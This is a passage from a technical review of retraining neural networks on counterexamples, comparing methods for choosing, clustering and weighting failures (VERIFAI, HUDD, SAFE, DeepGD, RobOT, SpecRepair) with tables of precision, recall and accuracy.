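| Random | 76.3 / 86.7 | 75.2 / 86.7 | 58.9 / 72.4 | 84.8 / 97.5 |
| Halton sequence | 79.2 / 86.7 | 78.4 / 87.3 | 56.4 / 66.9 | 86.5 / 96.0 |
| Cross-entropy | 77.8 / 78.0 | 76.3 / 77.2 | 61.4 / 70.1 | 86.7 / 85.4 |
| Random with minimum distance | 75.2 / 86.4 | 75.6 / 87.2 | 60.6 / 72.0 | 86.8 / 96.1 |

Training on counterexamples from random scenes raised recall on the cross-entropy failures by almost 24 points, slightly more than training on the cross-entropy counterexamples themselves. Ordinary augmentation raised it by only 2.5 points.

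In the other direction, training on cross-entropy counterexamples improved precision on every test set, so the detector drew fewer false boxes. But recall rose by less than 4 points on the random failures and by less than 2 on the Halton and minimum-distance failures, so the detector still missed many of the cars it had missed before.

The experiment's best evidence for spreading counterexamples out is that corrections from the concentrated cross-entropy search generalized less well than those from random search. Attempts to spread scenes more evenly than random sampling added little. However, the cross-entropy counterexamples were also much more severe, since the original detector found fewer than half of the cars in them. Their severity may have contributed to the poor recall elsewhere, much as the most extreme altered images reduced ordinary accuracy in adversarial training.

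Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) later built the method into *VERIFAI*, a toolkit for testing systems that contain neural networks. They recommend samplers that ignore earlier results, such as random and Halton sampling, for collecting diverse scenes. Samplers that respond to earlier results, such as cross-entropy, are better suited to finding many similar counterexamples quickly.

### Repeated rounds

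Dreossi and colleagues also ran the full loop for several rounds, using only random sampling. In each round they trained four detectors, adding counterexamples equal to 8%, 17%, 35% or 50% of the original training set, and then searched for new counterexamples to the best one. The table shows the best detector from each round, again with precision and then recall in per cent. They did not train on the counterexamples in the test sets.

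| Detector | Ordinary scenes | 1st set of counterexamples | 2nd set | 3rd set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.5 / 98.4 | 69.6 / 79.8 | – | – |
| After round 1 (17% added) | 98.8 / 99.1 | 82.0 / 92.2 | 59.2 / 84.1 | – |
| After round 2 (50% added) | 99.0 / 99.4 | 86.5 / 93.4 | 82.2 / 91.9 | 53.1 / 70.2 |
| After round 3 (17% added) | 99.7 / 99.7 | 83.8 / 91.2 | 81.0 / 90.4 | 87.9 / 94.7 |

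The best detectors improved slightly on ordinary scenes, so they showed no sign of side effects. A few others had lower precision than the original detector, but the largest drop was under 0.2 points.

Adding more counterexamples didn't reliably help. The best amount was 17% in the first round, 50% in the second and 17% again in the third. After the second round, precision on the first set of counterexamples was 86.5% with the largest addition and 72.9% with the smallest. The lower figure was below the 82.0% reached a round earlier, even though the earlier counterexamples stayed in the training data.

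New counterexamples became harder to find with each round. The search took about 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and Dreossi and colleagues stopped the fourth after more than 50 hours. They treat the rising search time as informal evidence that the detector was becoming more reliable. It suggests that failures were becoming rarer among random scenes, but the remaining ones were no milder. Each detector had lower precision on the counterexamples collected from it than the previous detector had on its own. Because every round used random sampling, the experiment couldn't test whether spreading counterexamples out would have reduced the number of rounds.

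Better results on images also do not guarantee a safe vehicle. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (2018) describes an experiment that retrained an image classifier on images it had misclassified and put it back into a simulated automatic braking system. The vehicle began braking earlier than before but still hit an obstacle placed in a difficult position, though at a lower speed.

### Error tables

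Past counterexamples can also help determine where to search next. Dreossi and colleagues recorded counterexamples in an error table, with a row for each counterexample and a column for each feature of the scene. Some features have a natural order, such as brightness and position, while others are unordered, such as the car model and background.

For the unordered features, they counted which values or combinations appeared most often among the failures. The most frequent cars were a white Porsche, a yellow Corvette and a light green Fiat, which all have unusual designs. The most frequent backgrounds were a narrow forest bridge, an indoor car park and a city centre, all full of visual detail.

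The paper applies principal component analysis to the ordered features to find the direction in which the counterexamples vary most. The sideways position of a car had the largest value in this direction, at 0.77, followed by brightness at 0.44, contrast at 0.33 and sharpness at 0.28. The paper first interprets a large value as a sign that the feature hardly matters, since the detector fails whatever the feature's setting, but later gives an example in which large values mean the detector is sensitive to those features. Counterexamples alone can't show which interpretation is right, because a feature may vary widely among failures simply as a result of varying widely among all scenes.

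Dreossi and colleagues then restricted the random search to the kinds of scene identified in the table. The restricted search found 329 counterexamples in 10,000 attempts, more than three times as many as an unrestricted random search.

They added 250 images generated this way to the original training set. On the random failures, the retrained detector had 74.9% precision and 86.6% recall, close to the 76.3% and 86.7% achieved with 750 random counterexamples. On the Halton failures, it did slightly better than the detector trained on 750 random counterexamples, but on the minimum-distance failures its recall was three points lower. The paper gives no result for the cross-entropy failures, which were the hardest.

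Dreossi and colleagues present this as similar accuracy from a third of the images, but the error table may not be the reason. In the first of the repeated rounds, adding 17% meant adding about 255 random counterexamples. On that round's test set, the resulting detector had 82.0% precision and 92.2% recall, compared with 80.0% and 91.5% for the detector trained with 750. So 250 random counterexamples might have worked as well as 250 from the error table. The table's clearer benefit is a faster search.

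The result also complicates the case for diversity. The error table narrowed the search to a few kinds of scene, yet the corrections generalized to other failures about as well as those from a search of the whole space. Perhaps unusual cars and cluttered backgrounds caused failures in many different scenes, so correcting a few examples of each was enough.

### When the data are too narrow

Later work gives stronger evidence that retraining on a very narrow set of counterexamples harms performance. *Scenic* (2020) introduced a programming language for describing scenes with random variation, and used it to retrain a car detector that had failed on one image. Replacing a tenth of the training data with slightly altered copies of that image reduced precision from 82.9% to 78.7%, presumably because the detector overfitted to them. Images from a broader scenario based on the same failure improved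 performance. The points added around a counterexample may therefore need to differ in more than small details.

Repeating hard examples can also crowd out other useful data. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) examined small networks trained on simple tasks with few enough possible inputs to check them all. In one task with 335,922 possible inputs, a network failed on only 42, all of which repeated one symbol at least six times. Retraining with many copies of such difficult inputs corrected the failures it targeted but increased the total number of failures, probably because the copies displaced distinct inputs from the training data. A later version removed duplicates from the ordinary data before adding difficult cases.

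*FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) tested spread on a much larger scale. It used fuzzing, which generates test inputs by repeatedly altering existing ones, called seeds. The seeds were images that a classifier had labelled correctly, and the alterations included fog, rain, blur and changes in brightness. Any altered image that the classifier mislabelled became a candidate for retraining.

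Three rules for choosing which seed to alter next differed widely in how many seeds ever produced a failure. TensorFuzz kept returning to a small group, so only 7% of the seeds did. With DeepHunter, which chooses seeds by probability, 65% did. A new rule, Equalized Sampling, limits how often frequently chosen seeds are picked again, and it raised the share to 78%.

The differences were largest on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Retraining raised accuracy on held-out failures by 24 percentage points with TensorFuzz, 77 with DeepHunter and 84 with Equalized Sampling. TensorFuzz also reduced accuracy on the original test images by 43 points, while Equalized Sampling increased it by 3. DeepHunter and Equalized Sampling gave similar results on three simpler collections of handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs. Most of the benefit therefore came from avoiding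 a very narrow set of seeds, and spreading the seeds further helped mainly on the most varied images.

The results for the original test images call for some caution because the seeds came from that test set. Under Equalized Sampling, the classifier trained on correctly labeled, altered copies of most of the test images before Vekariya and colleagues measured its accuracy on the originals. This gives Equalized Sampling, which has the widest spread, an unfair advantage when comparing side effects on accuracy. It doesn't explain why TensorFuzz reduced accuracy so severely.

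Vekariya and colleagues also tested seven criteria for measuring the fuzzer's coverage of the network's behaviour. The choice of criterion made little difference to retraining, although the slowest took about 25 times as long as the fastest.

### Spread and difficulty together

Spreading inputs out is not enough if the network already handles most of them correctly. *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering* (2019) found that counterexamples from a targeted search were more informative than Halton or random samples of rendered scenes.

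Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026), in *A Highly Efficient Diversity-based Input Selection for DNN Improvement Using VLMs*, separated the effects of diversity and difficulty. They fine-tuned three classifiers on images selected from a pool of ordinary images. They measured difficulty by the gap between the probabilities of the classifier's two most probable answers, where a small gap meant the classifier was uncertain. To measure diversity, they used a model trained on images and text to match each image with ten concepts, then compared the concepts across the selected images.

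Their combined method starts with a small group of the most uncertain images and then adds images that make the set more diverse. They compared it with choosing only the most uncertain images, and with a version that started from random images. The table shows each method's improvement as a percentage of the gain from fine-tuning on the whole pool, averaged over selections of different sizes.

| Images | Uncertainty only | Diversity only | Both |
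|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 55% | 36% | 79% |
| CIFAR-100 | 29% | 24% | 52% |
| ImageNet | 16% | 15% | 38% |

Diversity alone did worse than uncertainty alone in 13 of the 17 comparisons, but combining the two did best in all 17. Uncertain images are often similar to one another, while a diverse set may contain many images that the classifier already gets right. Every candidate in a counterexample loop is an input the network gets wrong, so the second problem does not arise. Diversity may therefore be more useful there than it was on its own in this experiment, but the experiment did not test this.

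*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared fifteen ways of choosing 50 to 200 inputs for retraining, on tasks involving images, film reviews, Android apps and steering angles. A method that maximised the spread of the inputs' features raised accuracy by 4.18 points on average, compared with 4.04 for random selection. As in the car-detector experiment, deliberate spreading was barely better than random selection.

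Another method chose the inputs whose activations inside the network were most unusual compared with those of its training data. It found many failures, as the network got 105 of every 125 selected inputs wrong, but retraining on them reduced accuracy by 0.28 points on average. The overall loss came from two settings with Android apps, where accuracy fell by 23 and 28 points. In the other settings, accuracy rose by about 2 points on average, still well below random selection's average across all settings.

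Diversity became more useful as the number of selected inputs grew. Selecting inputs by one measure of spread raised accuracy by 0.89 points with 50 inputs, the smallest gain in the comparison, and by 4.76 points with 200, the largest. A small set chosen for maximum spread may consist mostly of isolated, unusual inputs, while a larger one can also cover the ordinary cases between them.

Distance may also be a poor guide to which failures need separate corrections, because it doesn't determine whether two scenes fail for the same reason. The formula used by Dreossi and colleagues counts a new background as much as a new car model, even if only one of them affects the detector. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that retraining on one cluster of related failures helped much less with other clusters, which is a reason to spread counterexamples across causes as well as across the input space.

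## Clustering failures and selecting from a large pool

A test generator can produce failures much faster than anyone can use them. In *RobOT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran one fuzzer for 20 minutes on each of four image classifiers and collected an average of nearly 18,000 misclassified images per classifier. If the images are new photographs, someone also has to label each one before training. Engineers therefore select a subset, either by grouping failures that seem to have the same cause or by giving each input a score.

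These methods improve results on test inputs but do not prove anything about a whole region of the input space, so a retrained network that passes every test may still violate its specification.

### Grouping failures by cause

Grouping failures makes sense if those with different causes need different corrections. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this by retraining networks on 85% of the failures in one cluster. Accuracy rose on average by 67 to 87 percentage points on the rest of that cluster, depending on the dataset, but by only 16 to 32 points on other clusters.

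*Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) presents HUDD, a clustering method developed with IEE, a company that makes sensors for car interiors. One network in the paper classifies pictures of eyes into eight gaze directions. It got 5,371 test images wrong, too many for an engineer to inspect one by one.

HUDD first makes heatmaps that record how much each unit in the network contributed to the wrong answer. It starts from the score of the chosen class and works backwards, dividing each unit's contribution among the units that feed into it. Two images that fail for the same reason should have similar heatmaps, even if the images differ in other ways.

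HUDD measures the distance between two images as the Euclidean distance between their heatmaps. Each image starts as its own cluster, and HUDD repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds the least variation. It automatically picks the number of clusters beyond which further splitting barely makes them tighter. HUDD does this for every layer of the network and keeps the layer with the tightest clusters.

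For the gaze network, this produced 16 clusters, so an engineer who looks at five images from each inspects only 80 in total. In some clusters the pupil was barely visible, and in others the gaze was close to the boundary between two directions. Another cluster contained eyes looking straight ahead, for which the network had no class. More training images may help with the boundary cases, but choosing different counterexamples can't add the missing class.

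The engineers then collect new, unlabelled images, which HUDD matches to the clusters by comparing heatmaps. For each cluster, it selects the closest images, about 30% as many as there are failures in the cluster. People label the selected images, and HUDD duplicates some of them until all clusters are the same size, so that common causes of failure do not outweigh rare ones. Retraining uses these images and the original training data.

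### Clustering without access to the network

HUDD needs access to the network's internal units, which a supplier may not provide. It is also slow, taking 65 minutes to compute heatmaps for the new gaze images. In *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs*, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2022) replaced the heatmaps with features from VGG-16, a separate network trained on ordinary photographs. Their method, SAFE, took three minutes. It describes each image with 512 numbers, then uses principal component analysis to reduce them to 256.

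SAFE groups the failures with DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense areas. A failure is a core point if it has at least a set number of neighbours within a set distance. Core points within that distance of one another belong to the same cluster, so a cluster can have any shape. SAFE then selects the new images closest to the core points. Isolated failures belong to no cluster, so SAFE may select no new training images for a rare cause of failure.

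The clusters also depend on how the method represents its inputs. Attaoui and colleagues found that principal component analysis worked about as well on their images as a newer technique called UMAP. But when Zhang, Wang and colleagues clustered Android apps, switching from UMAP to principal component analysis reduced a standard measure of cluster quality from 0.83 to 0.06.

To find out how many images an engineer needs to see, Attaoui and colleagues asked 19 doctoral students to identify what the images in a cluster had in common. The students were right 89% of the time with five images, 84% with ten and 74% with fifteen. The differences were not statistically significant, but they give no reason to inspect more than five images.

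### What clustering adds to random choice

Both groups compared their method with labelling randomly chosen new images. The random selections contained as many images as HUDD's. The table gives test-set accuracy, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | Before retraining | Random images | HUDD | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 96.0% | 95.8% | 96.2% | 96.7% |
| Closed eyes | 88.0% | 92.3% | 94.4% | 96.3% |
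| Head position | 44.1% | 66.3% | 68.1% | 69.6% |
| Facial landmarks | 45.0% | 73.8% | 75.2% | 79.2% |
| Traffic signs | 81.7% | 92.7% | 93.0% | 93.5% |
| Eyeglasses | 84.1% | 96.7% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

HUDD did better than random choice on every task, by 0.3 to 2.1 points. SAFE's lead was 0.5 to 5.3 points, but the largest lead, on facial landmarks, is partly because SAFE used 659 images for that task, compared with 502 for the other two methods.

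Most of the improvement came from labelling new images, regardless of how they were chosen. On head position, randomly chosen images gave 22 of the 24 points that HUDD gained. The training data for that task had only six faces and the new images included two others, so almost any selection would have helped the network with unfamiliar faces.

Fahmy and colleagues also labelled random images, kept only those the network got wrong, and duplicated them until the set was as large as HUDD's balanced set. On five of the six tasks, this did worse than keeping all the random images. On the closed-eyes task, for example, the 336-image set contained only about 43 distinct failures, so each appeared roughly eight times. Correctly classified images seem to have been more useful than extra copies of the failures.

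Head position is an exception. According to the published counts, retraining on about 13 failures, each repeated about 55 times, worked slightly better than retraining on 481 different images. The count of 13 may be a mistake, because the network was wrong on more than half of the test images for this task, so 481 new images should have contained many more failures than that.

A more serious problem is that the same test set was used to select new images and to measure the improvement. HUDD and SAFE clustered the test-set failures and picked new images that resembled them. Neither method trained on the test images, but both used information about them that random selection did not. SAFE even leaves out new images whose causes of failure do not appear in the test set, on the grounds that they would not improve the test result. The advantage over random selection could be smaller or disappear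 on unseen violations of kinds that the test set does not contain.

### Varying one failing scene

The failures in a cluster have features in common, but those features are not necessarily what caused the failures. Most of the failures in a cluster might show a red car only because most of the cars in that part of the data are red. The error tables described earlier have the same weakness.

*Scenic* takes a more experimental approach, starting from one image that the car detector gets wrong and describing the scene as a short program. An engineer can then change one feature while keeping the others the same. Suppose the failing scene contains a red car, close to the camera and at an angle. The engineer first generates the same scene with cars of many colours. If the detector still fails on most of them, colour matters little. If it succeeds on most, red is probably part of the cause. The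 engineer repeats this for the background, distance and angle.

The new training data keeps features found to contribute to the failure close to their original values and lets the others vary freely. In the *Scenic* experiment, training on images generated from a scene broadened in this way improved the detector's performance on its original test set without enlarging the training set.

Changing one feature at a time can still miss a cause. If a short distance and an awkward angle are each enough to confuse the detector, correcting only one does not fix the failure, so neither looks like a cause. The method also needs a generator that controls every feature, and it analyses only one failure at a time. It is therefore better suited to understanding a single important failure than to sorting thousands.

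### Selecting by uncertainty and diversity

Scoring methods skip the search for causes. *DeepGini* (2019) ranks unlabelled inputs by how uncertain the network is about them. If the network gives m classes the probabilities p₁ to p_m, the score is

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_m²)

With two classes, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give the highest possible score, 0.5, while 0.99 and 0.01 give about 0.02. People then label the highest-scoring inputs for retraining. *DeepGini* reports that retraining on these inputs improved networks more than retraining on low-scoring inputs or on inputs chosen to activate many different units.

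A network is more likely to be wrong when it is uncertain, so an uncertainty score helps find failures among unlabelled inputs. But it misses inputs on which the network is confident but wrong. If every input in the pool is a known failure, ranking by uncertainty tends to select milder failures, which lie close to a decision boundary. It can also select many near-duplicates.

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *DeepGD*, added a measure of diversity to deal with the duplicates. They describe each image by its VGG-16 features and put the features of the selected images into a matrix F, with one row per image. The diversity of the selection is

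det(F · Fᵀ)

which is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. Take two images with two features each. If the features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the diversity is 1. If they are (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), it is only 0.01, and for two identical images it is zero.

DeepGD searches for a set of images with high average uncertainty and high diversity. A genetic algorithm starts with 700 random sets and improves them over 300 generations by combining the most uncertain images from pairs of sets and replacing images that add little uncertainty or diversity. Sets that do well on one measure often do worse on the other, so DeepGD selects the set that comes closest to the best value on both.

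Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared DeepGD with nine other methods on five networks and four image datasets. They report that DeepGD consistently guided retraining better than the others. It also found the largest number of distinct faults for a given number of labels, leading the second-best method by up to four points. The ranking of the other methods changed with the dataset, the network and the number of images.

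However, the measure of distinct faults may favour DeepGD. It clusters misclassified images, largely by their VGG-16 features, and counts how many clusters a selection covers. DeepGD uses the same features to choose diverse images, so it would probably cover many clusters even if they did not correspond to separate causes. The retraining results are better evidence because they don't depend on this count.

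### Mixing failures of different strengths

RobOT selects from altered images that a fuzzer or an attack has already generated. Each altered image keeps the label of the original, so no new labeling is needed, but training on all of them would take too long. RobOT's score is based on the training loss, which is high when the network is badly wrong.

The loss alone does not allow a fair comparison between images. A loss of 3 may be the worst that any permitted change can do to one photograph, while the loss on another could reach 10. Wang and colleagues therefore use a measure they call first-order loss, which estimates how much further the loss could rise:

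c(x) = ε · ‖g‖₁ − (x − x₀) · g

Here x₀ is the original image, x is the altered one and ε is the largest permitted change to any pixel. The gradient g gives the slope of the loss at x for each pixel, and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of these slopes. The first term is the rise in loss that the largest permitted change would cause if the slopes stayed constant. The second is the part of that rise already accounted for by the change from x₀ to x.

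Suppose an image has one pixel, ε is 1 and the slope is 2. An altered image that has moved 0.25 in the harmful direction scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. One that has moved the full distance scores 2 − 2 = 0, because no permitted change can make it worse. A low score therefore indicates a strong counterexample, at least compared with nearby images.

Wang and colleagues also give a formula for changes limited by their Euclidean length, but it leaves out the second term. As a result, an image altered as far as allowed in the worst direction would usually get a positive score instead of zero. The derivation measures the permitted distance from the altered image, whereas the definition measures it from the original.

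They tried two ways of using the score. Suppose scores run from 0 to 10 and there is room for 100 images. One strategy divides the range into equal bands, say ten, and picks ten images at random from each. The other takes the 50 images with the lowest scores and the 50 with the highest. Both strategies avoid training only on the strongest counterexamples, which the work on friendly adversarial training found can make learning harder.

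Both strategies did better than DeepGini in nearly every comparison. On attacked images, their average gain in robustness was 30% to 85% larger than DeepGini's, depending on which tool generated the training images. Wang and colleagues also retrained the classifiers on images from two standard attacks and tested them on images from three other generators. The table shows accuracy averaged over four datasets.

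| Generator of the test images | Both extremes | All levels | DeepGini |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 50.0% | 46.8% | 37.0% |
| DLFuzz | 41.4% | 39.8% | 31.9% |
| ADAPT | 45.3% | 42.5% | 33.4% |

Taking both extremes worked better than sampling all levels on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, photographs of house numbers, sampling all levels worked better against every generator. The improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar failures, since the classifiers were noticeably less accurate on them than on the kinds of attack used in training. On CIFAR-10, the best accuracy on unfamiliar failures was only 25%.

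After retraining on a tenth of the attack images, accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 0.3 percentage points on three datasets and by 1.7 points on the house-number dataset.

These experiments have no random baseline, so it is hard to judge how much the score mattered. DeepGini tended to select images with a low loss, and the other strategies may have done better only because they included a wider range of losses, as a random selection would have.

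Wang and colleagues also built a fuzzer that searches directly for images with very low or very high scores. In 20 minutes it produced about 13,700 failures per classifier, a quarter fewer than the fuzzer ADAPT, but retraining on them improved robustness more, averaging 51% compared with 34% for ADAPT.

### Do selectors beat random choice?

The main objection to all these methods is that random selection is often just as good, and the comparison by Zhang, Wang and colleagues supports this. Random selection improved accuracy more than DeepGini did in at least 16 of their 22 classification settings. Two methods designed for retraining achieved average gains of 2.9 and 4.0 points in these settings, less than several methods designed for other purposes. The largest average gain, 4.4 points, came from a method that selects inputs to produce as many different levels of activity as possible in the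 network's units. It took about an hour per dataset to choose inputs, while random selection took less than a tenth of a second.

That method lost its lead when the selections grew. In an additional test with 500 to 1,000 film reviews, it reduced accuracy by 0.2 points, while random selection raised accuracy by 4.5 points and DeepGini by 3.4. Only one of the fourteen other methods did better than random selection, raising accuracy by 4.9 points. It selects for geometric diversity, which DeepGD combines with uncertainty.

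Many of the networks also had little to gain from any selector. In about half of the 30 settings, random selection raised accuracy by less than one point or reduced it. The large gains came mainly from pools that contained adversarial inputs, which were unlike anything in the original training data.

Selectors may also become less reliable when the new inputs differ from the training data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that the ranking of methods stayed largely stable across five kinds of shift, but their examples concern finding failures and estimating accuracy, and the retraining results include some large exceptions. Selecting by the measure of spread that gave the best average gain with 200 inputs lost about 14 points in each of two settings where half the pool was Android apps from later years, while random selection gained slightly in both.

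One reply to the objection is that the comparison omitted some of the stronger candidates. It tested uncertainty and geometric diversity separately but not together, and did not include RobOT. DeepGD combines the two and did best in tests by Aghababaeyan and colleagues, although they also developed it.

Another reply is *MetaSel* (2025), a selector for fine-tuned networks, which are networks trained further for a new task or new data. The paper reports that it was the best at finding inputs the network gets wrong, for every network, selection size and degree of shift tested. But finding these inputs does not guarantee good retraining data. In the comparison by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, the method that found the most failures in classification tasks was the worst for retraining.

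The objection also applies less directly to a counterexample loop. Most pools in that comparison consisted largely of inputs the network already classified correctly, so a selector had to find failures as well as choose among them. In a loop, the search has already found the failures, and the selector mainly has to avoid choosing many versions of the same one. A fair test would give each method the same pool of confirmed failures and the same number of labels, include a random baseline, and measure the result on failures from a separate source. The HUDD and SAFE experiments don't use failures from a separate source, and the RobOT experiments don't include a random baseline.

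## Penalty weights that force counterexamples out

A well-chosen counterexample is no use if the network still gets it wrong after retraining. This can happen because training normally minimises an average loss, and one counterexample added to 10,000 ordinary points has only about 1/10,000 of the weight.

A model with a single weight θ illustrates this dilution. Suppose the target value of θ is 0 for each of the 10,000 ordinary points and 1 for the counterexample, and the loss is the average squared distance from θ to these targets. Training then gives θ = 1/10,001, close to the 0 it would give without the counterexample.

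Copying the counterexample increases its share. With 10,000 copies, θ rises to 0.5, and with 90,000 it rises to 0.9, but no number of copies raises it to 1. Copying has the same effect on the average as weighting the counterexample's loss by the number of copies, but it makes each pass over the data slower.

A large network is more flexible than this model and can often fit both the counterexample and the ordinary points. Dilution then mainly delays fitting the counterexample, which has little influence until the loss on the other points has almost stopped falling. A short retraining run may end before that.

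### Linear and squared penalties

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues avoid dilution by keeping the counterexamples out of the average. Their tool, SpecRepair, minimises

J(θ) + Σ μᵢ · max(0, −cᵢ(θ))

where cᵢ(θ) is the value of the satisfaction function at counterexample i, and μᵢ is that counterexample's penalty weight. If f_Sat is −0.2 at a counterexample, the penalty is 0.2μᵢ. Once the network satisfies the property there, the penalty is zero. Adding more ordinary data doesn't shrink the penalties, because only J is an average.

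A small example shows how large the penalty weight must be. The objective is J(θ) = θ² and the constraint is θ ≥ 1, so the solution is θ = 1. With a linear penalty, the loss is θ² + μ · max(0, 1 − θ). Its slope below θ = 1 is 2θ − μ, so the minimum is at θ = μ/2 when μ < 2 and at exactly θ = 1 when μ ≥ 2.

Squaring the violation gives θ² + μ · max(0, 1 − θ)² instead, which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 + μ). This gets closer to 1 as μ grows but never reaches it.

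| Penalty weight μ | θ with linear penalty | θ with squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.99 |

The squared penalty leaves θ below 1 because its slope approaches zero as the violation shrinks, while J still pulls θ down with a slope of about 2. Adding a margin fixes this. If the penalty enforces θ ≥ 1 + δ instead, the result is at least 1 once μ reaches 1/δ, so a margin of 0.01 needs a weight of 100.

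The threshold of 2 for the linear penalty is the problem's Lagrange multiplier, which measures how fast the best J improves as the constraint is loosened. Requiring only θ ≥ 0.99 would lower the best J from 1 to 0.9801, or about 2 per unit of loosening. With a weight below 2, a small violation therefore lowers J by more than it adds in penalty. More generally, in convex problems where multipliers exist, a linear penalty gives the constrained solution once each weight exceeds its multiplier.

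### Where the guarantee breaks down

The multipliers for a deep network are unknown before training. Because the training problem is also not convex, even a penalty weight above the multiplier may make the right solution optimal only among nearby solutions.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, illustrate this with a one-variable problem: minimise cos θ for θ between 0 and π/2, subject to sin θ ≤ ε. With ε = 0.6, the answer is θ ≈ 0.64, where the objective J is 0.8 and the multiplier is 0.75. They use the problem to criticise the common practice of adding the constraint function itself to the loss with a fixed weight. This rewards the model for over-satisfying the constraint, and no weight gives the right answer here. They exempt penalties that apply only when the constraint is violated, as SpecRepair's do.

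Such a penalty does better here, but it can still fail. At θ = π/2, J is zero and the violation is 0.4, so the penalised loss is 0.4μ. For any weight below 2, this is lower than the loss of 0.8 at the right answer, even though the multiplier is only 0.75. A weight above 2 gives the right answer the lowest loss overall, but gradient descent may not find it, because the sine curve, and therefore the penalty, is nearly flat close to π/2. With μ = 10, a run that starts above about 1.47 still ends at π/2. Heavier weights narrow this range of starting points but don't eliminate it.

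One of the networks that Boetius and colleagues constructed for their theory has a satisfaction function that is completely flat around the worst counterexamples, so gradient-based retraining cannot remove them at any penalty weight.

Retraining can also fail on a convex problem. For the linear models in their database index, Boetius and colleagues compared SpecRepair with an exact solver, which finds a repair whenever one exists. When predictions had to be within 100 positions of the truth, 72% of the models met the specification after exact solving and 58% after SpecRepair. With a tolerance of 150 positions, the figures were 97% and 94%. The penalty may not explain the whole gap, since SpecRepair was limited to two rounds and 150 training iterations.

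### SpecRepair's doubling rule

SpecRepair sets the weights without needing the multipliers' values. It starts each round by giving every counterexample a weight of 1. After each retraining, it tests the network on the counterexamples and doubles the weight of each one that still violates its property. Retraining stops once none do.

In the small problem above, a weight of 1 gives θ = 0.5, which fails the test, and a weight of 2 gives θ = 1, which passes. If the multiplier were 100, the rule would need eight training runs and end at 128. Doubling reaches any threshold quickly and overshoots it by less than a factor of two, provided every run finds the minimum. But if two counterexamples can't both be satisfied, their weights double until time runs out.

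Bauer-Marquart and colleagues compared SpecRepair with three other tools. nRepair leaves the original network unchanged and sends violating inputs to a modified copy. DL2 translates logical requirements into an extra loss term with one fixed weight and does not prove the result is safe. Minimal modification uses a verifier to calculate the smallest change to the network's weights that corrects its behaviour.

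The first test had 36 ACAS Xu repairs, 33 of them for φ2, with a limit of three hours each.

| Tool | Successful repairs | Median share of advisories unchanged | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRepair | 28 | 99.5% | 300 or 573 s |
| nRepair | 29 | 87.6% | 10 s |
| DL2 | 3 | 93.4% | 10,841 s |
| Minimal modification | 0 | – | timed out |

The paper gives two different medians for SpecRepair's time, and nRepair was far faster than either. nRepair also repaired one more network, but it changed about one advisory in eight, compared with about one in 200 for SpecRepair.

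Six of SpecRepair's eight failures were timeouts, and in the other two the verifier was inconclusive. In a typical repair, verification took 265 seconds, while removing the counterexamples took 13. Boetius and colleagues later repaired more networks with the same penalty method, and they attribute the gain to improvements in how the tool works with the verifier.

These results also include the 14.5% accuracy that Boetius and colleagues reported for one repair, with the same network and falsifier, so a misprint is less likely. Either the falsifier's counterexamples disrupt that network, or the two evaluations share a fault.

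The second test consisted of 100 repairs on each of two image classifiers. Each repair had to make the network's answer for one image stable under changes of up to 0.03 per pixel.

| Classifier | Tool | Successful repairs | Median test accuracy | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | SpecRepair | 100 | 96.0% | 164 s |
| Handwritten digits | nRepair | 84 | 97.3% | 36 s |
| Handwritten digits | DL2 | 10 | 91.9% | 18,839 s |
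| CIFAR-10 | SpecRepair | 88 | 69.6% | 4,270 s |
| CIFAR-10 | DL2 | 100 | 61.8% | 26,724 s |

The digit classifier's accuracy was 97.8% before repair, so protecting a single image with SpecRepair lowered it by nearly two percentage points. SpecRepair protected ten images at once in all ten attempts, and accuracy fell to 93.1%. With 25 images, it succeeded in three of four attempts, and accuracy fell to 93.5%. nRepair failed on every group. Retraining took 161 of SpecRepair's 164 seconds here.

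On CIFAR-10, DL2 repaired every case, but SpecRepair did not. The accuracy figures do not measure side effects well, because the classifier's initial accuracy was only 58.6%. Both tools usually raised that accuracy, presumably because the original training had stopped too early.

DL2's poor results elsewhere are weak evidence against a fixed weight, because the tools differ in much more than their weighting. DL2 has no verifier in its loop, trains for a set number of iterations and, on ACAS Xu, used a loss designed for a different kind of task. Its times on the digits are also inflated, because each is the sum of five runs with different weights.

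### What a heavy weight costs

In the small problem, every weight above 2 gives the same minimum, but a very heavy weight is harmless only if training finds that minimum exactly. Suppose gradient descent starts at θ = 0 with a step size of 0.1 and stops once θ is at least 1. With μ = 4, it stops after four steps at θ = 1.18, where J is 1.39. With μ = 100, it stops after one step at θ = 10, where J is 100, although further training would bring θ back down.

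Many training algorithms limit such jumps. Adam, which Boetius and colleagues used on ACAS Xu, rescales each step according to the size of recent gradients, so a heavy weight mainly affects the step's direction. The network's parameters then move in whatever direction corrects the counterexample fastest, and the original task has little influence on the step.

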